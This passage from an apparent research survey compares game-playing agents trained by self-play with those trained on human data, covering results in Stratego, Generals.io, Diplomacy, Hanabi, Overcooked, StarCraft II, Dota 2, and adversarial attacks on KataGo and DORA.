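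The researchers also built a version for Barrage Stratego, a faster game with 8 pieces a side instead of 40. Its self-play policy, without search, won 50-game series against the players then ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The closest series was against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, who lost 21–26 with 3 draws. He then played a second series against the same policy with search added. Although he already knew how the program tended to set up its pieces, he lost by more, 14–31 with 5 draws.

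Ataraxos's belief model and search both treat the opponent as a copy of Ataraxos, an assumption Brown and Sandholm had taken care to avoid. Sokota and colleagues used dropout to prepare the belief model for opponents "such as humans," and they also limited how far the search could move from the policy learned in self-play.

Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of this limit on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of games. The policy without search rated 2,095, and search raised it to 2,218. Without the limit, search lowered the rating to 1,733. They explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of the program's own play that other opponents don't share. Assuming that strangers play as it does can help a program when it makes only modest changes to an already sound policy, but the assumption is dangerous without such a limit.

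The estimates of hidden pieces mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced the belief model with a model of an opponent who plays at random, the rating was still 2,148, above that of the policy without search. The 70-point difference between the two belief models is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

People who played Ataraxos found its pieces hard to identify from the way they moved, and it made some bluffs that human players consider far too risky. Although it had no model of human players, it felt "preternaturally lucky" to them because it always seemed to have the right piece in the right place and its opponents seemed to do "as it wants."

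### Generals.io

Two projects studied Generals.io, one with human data and one without. Each player starts with a single general on a grid, builds up an army, and tries to capture the other's general. Fog hides everything except a player's own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and army. Each turn lasts half a second.

Matej Straka built the first agent for his master's thesis. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka (2026) writes that he downloaded 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320 that involved strong players. He then trained a policy to copy the recorded human actions, a method called behavioral cloning. This policy reached roughly the top 150 on the site's public ranking. Self-play took it into the top 100, but its style was very aggressive and good defenders could beat it. Straka then added rewards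 for gaining land, army and castles, and trained the agent against a small pool of its earlier versions. It reached the top 25 and won about one game in ten against the very best humans.

In this project, human games substituted for computing power. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never captures the enemy general on a full-sized board, so it almost never gets the win signal it needs to learn from. The first agent therefore started by copying people. For the second agent, Straka wrote a simulator about 10,000 times faster, and he and his colleagues began training with the two generals only a few cells apart, moving them farther apart as the agent improved. The agent could then learn from wins and losses alone, so they dropped the human games, the extra rewards and the pool of earlier versions.

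*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports the second agent's results in the public rankings over two months from April 2026. The agent was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Counting some games up to September, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, 189–67. It beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32–18. The researchers used the same version throughout, and the opponents knew they were playing a bot. Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to find a weakness in a fixed policy, but the agent still won five of the last seven. Straka reports that the agent has since fallen to second place on the ladder and that other people are building on the code he released.

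Straka and colleagues found something like a belief model inside the agent's network, although the agent has no separate one. One of the network's 56 attention heads, which are components that weigh different parts of the input, tracks where the enemy general is likely to be. After the two sides have met but before the general is visible, this head concentrates on the correct block of nine cells on 32% of turns, and on that block or a neighboring one on 79%. Random guessing would achieve 1.6% and 12%. These figures come from 2,048 self-play games, so they describe how well the agent locates the general of a copy of itself. The researchers did not establish how much the agent's moves depend on this head.

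### Weaknesses that experts missed

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent, DORA, from scratch for the two-player version of Diplomacy, in which one player commands France and the other Austria. They invited several top players of this version to official games and let them practice against the agent as much as they liked beforehand. DORA played 26 games, 13 on each side. It won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, which wins only about a third of games between equal opponents. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

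Bakhtin and colleagues then trained other programs solely to beat a fixed version of DORA. A simple program that treated DORA as a black box won 77% of its games. The strongest started from a copy of DORA's networks and won 90.5%. When DORA did extra searching during play, this program still won 85.8%.

An agent can therefore be far stronger than the best people and still be far from equilibrium. The experts had found no reliable way to win, but a few people failing to find a weakness in a limited number of games is weak evidence that none exists. The result may also change as people gain experience against an agent. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat the leading programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II (AlphaStar) after playing against them for longer. Nobody can calculate exploitability directly in Stratego, because finding the best response to a policy takes too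 much computation. Niemeijer's 20 games are evidence that Ataraxos is hard for a human champion to exploit, but they do not show how it would do against an opponent built to beat it.

### Prediction and exploitation

A program's score against people does not measure how well it predicts them. Pluribus, like professionals, usually avoids entering a hand by merely calling the big blind, so its policy would forecast their play on that point quite well. A "donk bet," in which a player ends one betting round with a call and starts the next by betting, is conventionally considered an error. Pluribus makes this bet far more often than professionals do, so its policy would overpredict how often they make it.

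Ataraxos should have a similar problem with Flags. People consider a back corner hard to defend, so they put their Flag there less often than Ataraxos does. A belief model trained on its games will tend to overestimate the chance that a human opponent's Flag is there. The program can still win if its other advantages are large enough, so a win doesn't rule out this mistake.

Nor does a score measure how much a program could have won. The results of the second Generals.io agent against people, grouped by rating, give some idea of the possible range:

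| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |

The agent does better against weaker players without knowing anything about them, so its skill does not depend on facing opponents as strong as itself. But players rated below 80 still won 40 games. An agent that knew their typical mistakes might have won some of those games, or luck might have decided them however the agent played. The table does not show which explanation is right, but exploiting these players better could raise the win rate against them by at most 12 percentage points.

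Poker has no such ceiling nearby, because a player can win more or less money from the same opponent. In the betting game with a pot of 1 coin, a bettor who plays the equilibrium strategy earns 0.75 coins on average whatever the caller does. Against a caller who calls only a quarter of the time, a bettor who always bluffs earns 0.875 coins on average.

Something like this may have happened when Ferguson played Pluribus. He lost less than Elias did, and Brown and Sandholm suggest that luck, skill or his cautious tendency to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations may explain it. Extra bluffs work well against an opponent who folds too often, but Pluribus kept to its fixed policy, partly because the known techniques for learning an opponent's habits needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. The match therefore doesn't show how much Ferguson's caution would have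 lost him against a program that adapted to it.

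## Self-play agents among human-like players in Diplomacy, Hanabi and Overcooked

In the two-player matches, a program gained when its human opponent made a mistake, whether or not it had predicted the mistake. A program that needs the other player's help can be hurt by that player's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games in which a program moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the program takes the branch where the person's best reply leaves it 3 points, and if the person blunders it gets 7. In the cooperative game, it takes the branch that gives both players 8 points if the person replies well, but only 1 if the person blunders.

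Researchers have measured how much human data matters by training similar agents with and without it, then having them play with people or with programs that imitate people.

### Diplomacy without messages

In "no-press" Diplomacy, players can communicate only through their orders, but they still need each other. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack that player orders. A player who gains 18 of the 34 supply centers wins outright. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%.

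In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate human play in 46,148 online games. On each turn, their agent, SearchBot, takes each player's most likely orders from the network and uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will play like the network afterwards. In 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

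Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player version of DORA, their two-player champion, without using human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn, so DORA relies on two networks. A value network estimates how well each player will do from a position, and a proposal network suggests sets of orders. At each position in a self-play game, DORA samples 250 proposals for each player and keeps up to 50 of the most likely. It then uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them, evaluating the resulting positions with the value network. The players mostly follow that equilibrium. Training moves the value network's estimates toward the equilibrium's values and the proposal network's probabilities toward those of the equilibrium, so the next round of games starts from better proposals.

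This loop can't learn from good orders that the network never proposes. In one game, an early version of the agent, playing France, advanced an army that only two of Austria's more than four million possible sets of orders could trap. The agent didn't consider either, but human players found them quickly. DORA therefore also searches for new orders. It takes a strong set of orders, picks a spot on the map, and randomly changes the orders of the units near that spot. If one of these variations does better against the current equilibrium than the player's existing options, DORA adds it to them and recomputes the equilibrium.

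Bakhtin and colleagues then put one copy of an agent at a table with six copies of another:

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 14.3% (equal play) | 1.1% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 7.5% and 3.2% (two separate training runs) |
| Agent started from human play | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| DipNet, an older imitation of human play | 0.8% | 0.0% |

DORA scored 11.0% among human-like players, while DipNet scored 0.8% in the same seat, so skill learned in self-play is of some use among such players. But DORA did not reach an equal share, whereas Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. Higher scores may be possible with further training. Another agent trained from scratch improved from 3.5% to 8.0% among SearchBots after a short period of extra training with the search for new orders.

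Each program does badly when it is alone among players who share a different way of playing, and SearchBot does much worse in that position than DORA. DORA's poor result can't be explained by its being the weaker player, because SearchBot would then have done well among six DORAs, where it scored only 1.1%.

The scores of 7.5% and 3.2% come from two DORAs whose training differed only in its random seed. They show that DORA's difficulty is not limited to human-like players, and that self-play does not always lead to the same style of play. A DORA from another run is as unfamiliar an opponent as SearchBot. The two runs seem to have settled on different equilibria, in the sense discussed earlier.

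The agent that scored 36.3% began with networks trained on human games and improved them by a similar method. Its result shows that seven-player Diplomacy is not too hard for this kind of learning. The comparison is imperfect because this agent also drew its proposals from a fixed imitation of people throughout training and did not search for new orders. Human data made it much better suited to playing among human-like players, but it scored only 3.2% among DORAs.

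Bakhtin and colleagues did not test the seven-player agents against people. SearchBot is a reasonable substitute for human opponents because it was built from human games and did well against human players, but six copies of one program play more alike than six people would. An unfamiliar agent is therefore probably at less of a disadvantage in a game with people.

### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi shows how such private ways of playing arise. Suppose that early in training, one copy of an agent happens to hint "red" slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The other copy gains by playing its newest card after a red hint, which makes the hint more useful, and the pair soon has a code. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned this signal with red and yellow hints. In Hu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, one agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner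 to discard its first card, while a separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

A perfect Hanabi score is 25. Copies of a good self-play agent average about 24 when they play together, but learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired them.

Other-Play, the method that led agents to choose the 0.9 lever, randomly relabels the five colors when agents train on Hanabi. An agent can't make red mean "play your newest card" if its partner may see that hint as blue. Adding Other-Play to one self-play method raised the average score between separately trained agents from about 2.5 to 15.3. Agents can still develop some arbitrary codes that don't depend on a particular color. For example, one agent used a hint of any color to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

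Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, address the problem by controlling how an agent interprets its partner's moves. At the first level, the agent learns to play as if all past moves were random but all future moves will be sensible. A random player's hint that a card is green reveals only that the card is green, so no code can develop. The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to use the facts they reveal. In a version of the cat-and-dog game, agents trained this way remove the wall and collect the sure 5 points, while self-play agents from separate runs use the light and gain or lose 10 depending on whether their codes match.

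Training can then repeat with the first-level agent in place of the random player. A second-level agent can infer, for example, that a partner who avoids an attractive move probably knows a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has a single solution for a given starting policy and training setting, so in theory agents trained separately end up with the same policy.

They tested these agents with copies of themselves, with agents from other runs, and with Clone Bot, which they trained by behavioral cloning on games from an online board game site. The average scores were:

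| Agent | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

None of the four agents learned from human games, yet their scores with Clone Bot range from less than 1 to nearly 17, so the method of self-play matters a great deal, not only the use of human data. Agreement among agents isn't enough either. Those trained with Other-Play had largely converged on hints about a card's number, which worked well between them but less well with Clone Bot's imitation of human play.

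In three-player Hanabi, the best off-belief agent scored 14.1 with Clone Bot, while Clone Bot scored 17.5 with copies of itself. Some of that gap presumably comes from human habits that reasoning from the rules doesn't reproduce.

### Hanabi with people

To test Other-Play with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. Games with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, and teams lost all their lives in 45% of them, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for the self-play agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for human pairs on the website Hanab.live and 15 for the best rule-based agents with people. Because the conditions differed, small differences between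 the two studies' scores mean little.

Two differences also favor these scores over those with Clone Bot. In the trial with people, a team that lost all its lives kept its points, while the off-belief experiments counted such a game as zero. People are also much better than a cloned policy at learning a partner's habits during a game.

In a 2021 experiment, 29 people played three games of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, whose hand-written rules include common human conventions, without knowing which was which. The scores were not significantly different, but the participants preferred SmartBot and said that they trusted and understood it more. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant complained of the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Even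 the three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play strongly preferred SmartBot.

In a larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight Hanabi agents and rated their teamwork. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. Other-Play's ratings were low, comparable to SmartBot's, although it scored better than any other agent in the test when paired with a range of unfamiliar programs. Agents trained without human data can therefore be better liked than SmartBot, whose programmer wrote human conventions into it. The study left out agents that imitate people because the models were not public, so it can't show what human data would have added.

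Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, and some of their complaints were about basic logic. When they pressed it after an agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent could already have known that the card was unplayable. An agent can learn to avoid such moves from the rules of the game. The team's score predicted the ratings only weakly, so a designer who trains for points alone may miss much of what people object to.

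### Overcooked

In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two players control cooks in a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and every delivery earns the pair 20 points. Both players can see the whole game, but they have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and split the games into halves. They used behavioral cloning to build a human model from each half, the first for training agents and the second for testing them. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained within a population of agents, and agents that began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first human model.

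The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues then paired the agents with 60 people, each of whom played with only one kind. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also did better with people than people did with each other. In the kitchens where it had no advantage, the cloned model often imitated human play poorly.

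The self-play agents failed in simple ways. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually acted as if traffic would run in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's policy to predict what the people would do, a more direct test of prediction than scores. The self-play and population policies predicted poorly, and the cloned models did much better.

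Human data gave agents a smaller advantage with real people than with the cloned model that stood in for them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the self-play agents' habits. In a cramped kitchen, for instance, a person could learn the route the agent always took with its soup and stay out of the way. A cloned model can't adapt like this, so tests that use one probably overstate how badly self-play agents do with people.

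Carroll and colleagues also suggested that the human model might have helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations, in which case any source of variety might work. They thought this unlikely, but proposed testing it by training a single agent on many different kitchens. Jha and colleagues later did so, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that self-play across many kitchens was enough for an agent to work well with people.

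Zhang and colleagues varied their agent's training partners as well as its kitchens, again without human data. They had 73 people play with their agent and five others in two kitchens that their agent had never seen. It earned the highest average return, higher even than agents that had trained in those kitchens, and the participants rated it the most adaptable. But none of the other agents had learned from people, so the experiment doesn't show how it would compare with one that had, like Carroll and colleagues' third agent.

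Training in varied kitchens did not remove all arbitrary habits. Zhang and colleagues found that when holding an onion beneath a pot, agents from some training runs tended to move left, while agents from others tended to move up toward the pot. In a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of two goals, agents trained in varied settings but only with themselves handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners.

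Other recent work also tries to do without recorded games. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, block off some of the situations an agent can reach in training so that it meets many imperfect partners, and they report good results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds training partners from published findings about the limits of human perception and movement. This approach has not yet been tested with people. These partners would still count as human models under the definition used here, so a restricted AI could not use them.

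### Conventions and other facts about people

Self-play agents might do badly with people because they lack knowledge of people, or only because they don't know which conventions their partners use. The second explanation accounts for much of the evidence. Separately trained DORA agents do badly with each other, and so do separately trained self-play agents in Hanabi, although no person is involved. Off-belief learning recovers most of the points that self-play agents lose with a model that imitates human players, just by preventing arbitrary conventions.

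An agent may also need little information to learn a convention. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses more than 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from Hanab.live, all by players who follow the H-Group conventions, a shared set of hand-crafted strategies. It trains agents to imitate these players, for others to test against, and releases only 3,079 games so that researchers must build compatible agents from a small sample.

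Other failures come from wrong assumptions about a partner's speed or preferences rather than from conventions. Carroll and colleagues tried a planning program that assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible, and much of its loss came from people moving far more slowly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained with varied self-play partners, a method called Fictitious Co-Play, added onions to the tomatoes and made a worthless soup. Its training partners had different habits, but they all tried to make the highest-scoring soup.

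*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) provides a rough measure of how often people's play fits a convention used in training. Its agent, CoMeDi, trained with partners that follow deliberately different conventions and then played Overcooked with 25 people. Of 5,000 situations from these games, 2,349 matched one of the conventions with a probability above 50%. In the rest, no convention passed that threshold. People may have been mixing conventions, switching between them, or using one that the training had not included.

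The Diplomacy agent that started from human play scored lower among SearchBots as self-play continued, falling from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. When Bakhtin and colleagues also let the proposal network used in training change, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. If human games had only identified which equilibrium people use, more self-play should have improved the agent within that equilibrium. One likely reason for the decline is that human play isn't an equilibrium, so self-play keeps moving the agent away from it. Even an agent that begins with the right conventions may therefore need continuing information about people to keep them.

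## Training against varied opponents

An agent that has played only copies of itself has learned to deal with one set of habits, which the people it meets may not share. A remedy that needs no human data is to train it with many artificial players whose habits differ, so that any person will resemble at least some of them. Researchers have tried this with artificial opponents in competitive games and artificial partners in cooperative games.

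### AlphaStar's league

In the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Players see only the enemy units that are near their own. An early attack with a few cheap units may beat a player who invests in growth, a solid defense may beat the early attack, and investing in growth may beat the solid defense. Training by self-play can cycle through these strategies indefinitely, as the two copies do in matching pennies.

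Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind's program AlphaStar deals with these cycles. The researchers keep a "league," a growing collection of frozen copies saved from several agents at different times, and the agents in training play against members of it. An older method, fictitious self-play, has an agent play all past versions equally often, which wastes many games on opponents it already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar's main agents meet an opponent more often the more they lose to it. Agent A plays frozen opponent B with probability

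f(P[A beats B]) / [sum over every C in the league of f(P[A beats C])], where f(x) = (1 − x)^p.

P[A beats B] is A's estimated chance of winning, and the positive number p sets how strongly the rule favors the hardest opponents. Suppose the league has three members, and A beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the values of f are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays about 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. An agent that trained for its average result could ignore a rare strategy that beats it. Vinyals and colleagues concentrate training on the hardest opponents to push the agent toward the policy with the best worst-case result, which the minimax theorem supports.

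The league trains three kinds of agent. Main agents are the ones the researchers want to make strong. They play 35% of their games against themselves, 50% against past league members chosen by the rule above, and 15% against old exploiters and earlier main agents that they can no longer beat. Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. League exploiters play against the whole league and look for strategies that no member can beat. An exploiter can be useful without being good at StarCraft in general, because a single trick that works forces the main agents to learn an answer.

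When an exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against its targets, or reaches its time limit, a frozen copy joins the league. A main exploiter then returns to its starting point to look for something new, and a league exploiter does so in a quarter of cases. Vinyals and colleagues ran 12 agents for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 members. They counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

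A smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races, measured how much the exploiters helped. On its rating scale, a bot that never acts has 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" bot has 603. Main agents reached 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The researchers also compared ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 from an even mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents, but the self-play agent forgot more. Against the past version that gave it the lowest win rate, it won 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the mixture.

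The final agents played 90 games against people on StarCraft's official online service, under anonymous accounts. They won 61, which placed them above 99.8% of ranked players. Like DeepNash's games on Gravon, these do not show how AlphaStar would do against people who play it repeatedly to find a weakness, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

### AlphaStar's human data

Much of the league's variety came from human play. Before any self-play, Vinyals and colleagues trained policies by behavioral cloning on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then refined them on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. These cloned policies already ranked above 84% of human players. Every agent in the league started from them, and exploiters returned to them when reset.

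People also influenced the later training. A penalty kept each agent's choices close to those of the cloned policy, which made that policy a human anchor, meaning a policy copied from people toward which training pulls an agent. Some of the time, the main agents also earned extra rewards for following the opening and the choice of units from a randomly chosen human game. The smaller experiment tested these uses of human data one after another:

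| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloned policy alone, with no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
| Same, plus the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| Same, plus rewards for following human games | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which has a rating of 418. Starting from human play and then training with unrestricted self-play produced a rating only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Most of the later gain came from keeping the agents close to human play throughout training.

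Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of discovering new strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it spends resources on aircraft it can't yet use well, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and win with it. The agent and its copies therefore never find air strategies, so they never learn to defend against them. A league can contain only strategies its members can find, and here human games provided many of them.

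The experiment used limited training, so it leaves open whether self-play alone can master StarCraft. But it does mean that AlphaStar isn't evidence that artificial variety is enough. A restricted AI could not train in a league like AlphaStar's, because the cloned policy is a model of human players.

### Large-scale self-play without human games

Without using recorded games, OpenAI trained a program to play Dota 2, a game of similar size in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a structure in the other team's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that the program, OpenAI Five, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. They also randomized parts of the game, such as which heroes appeared and which items the heroes bought. They considered this necessary for handling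 the range of situations that human opponents create.

The program still depended on what people know about Dota. The team used its familiarity with the game to design rewards for things like collecting resources, wrote fixed rules for buying items, and limited play to 17 of the 117 heroes. This knowledge is about the game and includes little about how its players think.

OpenAI Five trained for ten months and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Berner and colleagues then let the public play it for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of the 7,257 games, and 99.0% when the 3,140 games that people abandoned are excluded. Its 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams, so 13 were to teams that had already beaten it. Some of these teams may have found a weakness they could use again, or may simply have been very good. Four days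 is also a short time for people to look for weaknesses.

The Generals.io agent that topped the game's public rankings in 2026 had even less variety in its opponents. Straka and colleagues trained it for seven days on four graphics processors, always against its current self, with a small bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. They deployed an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which they suggest preserved ways of handling opponents that the newest version no longer met. From early in training onward, the averaged version led the newest one by a mean of 65 Elo points.

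In a 2026 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, ordinary self-play with a simple correction for swings did as well as or better than more elaborate methods on standard games of imperfect information. So a program does not seem to need a population of opponents to beat people in two-player zero-sum games of moderate size. Cooperative games are a harder test because an agent has no minimax guarantee when it plays with an unfamiliar partner.

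### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea of training against past opponents to cooperation. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saves three versions of each: the untrained agent, the agent at half its final score, and the finished agent. It then freezes these 96 partners and trains one new agent to get the best results with all of them.

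Partners trained from different starting points settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass on in a narrow kitchen. Earlier versions of these partners are less skilled. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to learn to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, in five kitchens like those Carroll and colleagues used. With a cloned model of human play as the partner, Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, while agents trained without the earlier versions averaged 4.7. With a partner that moved at random, the two groups averaged 8.6 and 1.0, respectively. Training with more partners also helped, though the gains shrank. With the cloned model, agents trained with 4 starting points averaged 8.4 deliveries, those with 16 averaged 10.2, and those with 128 averaged 10.8.

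In the study with people, 114 online participants each played 20 one-minute rounds with different agents and earned 10 cents for every dish their team served. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more dishes overall than teams with any other agent, and at least as many in every kitchen. One of the other agents had trained with a cloned human model, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to that one too, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

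This is the best evidence that artificial partners can replace human data, but the comparison used little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and used half of the data to build a single cloned partner for training. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work even better.

The players' movements suggest why the method worked. People in the study stood still much of the time. A Fictitious Co-Play agent encounters this in training because some of its partners are untrained or half-trained, but an agent that trains only with skilled partners never does. Participants noticed the difference, and one wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me." The Fictitious Co-Play agent also divided its cooking between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favored one pot.

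### Other sources of variety

Slow human players resemble partly trained agents, but people may also have preferences that no agent in the training pool shares. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the person who cooked only tomato soup was paired with an agent whose training partners had all learned to cook onions, because tomato soup takes many extra moves in that kitchen. More partners of this kind would also learn to cook onions.

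Later methods try to create variety that random starting points don't provide. CoMeDi, the agent in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trains its partners to score well with copies of themselves and badly with one another, which pushes them toward different conventions. Another part of the training keeps them from getting those bad scores by simple sabotage. CoMeDi was the only agent in that study to score higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

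CoMeDi's agent needed the extra conventions because the one equivalent to ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations that belonged to a particular convention. The researchers attribute CoMeDi's strength both to finding several human-like conventions and to handling departures from them more robustly.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on a population of simulated partners to produce new ones. The researchers can then adjust the model with a small amount of human play so that the partners it generates are more like real people.

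The newest work varies the task as well as the partner. Agents that train across many kitchens, like those described earlier, can't memorize a route and have to respond to where their partner is. Researchers don't need a theory of how partners differ to create this kind of variety, because the new situations come from changing the kitchen. However, the partners in this training all still played for the highest score.

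### Opponents built to win

Training a new program solely to beat an agent is a harder test of the agent's weaknesses than matches against people who play normally.

KataGo learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human, and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacker only in games against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with older, weaker ones and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had a nearly exact model of this one opponent.

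The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule against such passes and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

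The attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. KataGo beats the best humans, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to repair weaknesses that are easy to find. This one survived because no copy of KataGo would play such poor moves, so training rarely produced the positions in which KataGo blunders. Human experts have since learned the attack and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

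Programs that beat DORA at two-player Diplomacy exposed a similar gap in a game where players choose their moves secretly and at the same time. Bakhtin and colleagues produced the strongest one, which won up to 90.5% of games against DORA, by continuing DORA's own training but making it look for a best response to a frozen DORA. A version that learned only new estimates of positions, and kept DORA's proposals for orders, won 65.7%. The researchers point out that beating a fixed agent is much easier than being hard to beat, because the exploiter doesn't need to balance its own choices.

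### Population size and the cost of attack

A larger population of opponents might close the gap left by one missing kind of opponent. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in two small two-player zero-sum games. They trained one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting points. They then froze the agent, trained new attackers against it, and measured how much training an attacker needed before it came out ahead.

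In Laser Tag, where two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat an agent that had trained for 25 million steps in self-play. Attackers also beat an agent that had trained against 80 opponents, but they had to train for almost twice as long. Preparing that agent took about 80 times as much computing power.

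The result was different in the second game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Attackers could beat self-play agents only after the researchers added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless signals. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but they could confuse the trained agents. Training against two opponents made an agent clearly more robust, and adding more, up to 16, brought no further gain.

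Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends more on how many distinct strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. Simple Push has only a handful of strategies. If they are right, training against a population of opponents will work well in games with few sensible strategies, but social life probably has many.

### Which people a population covers

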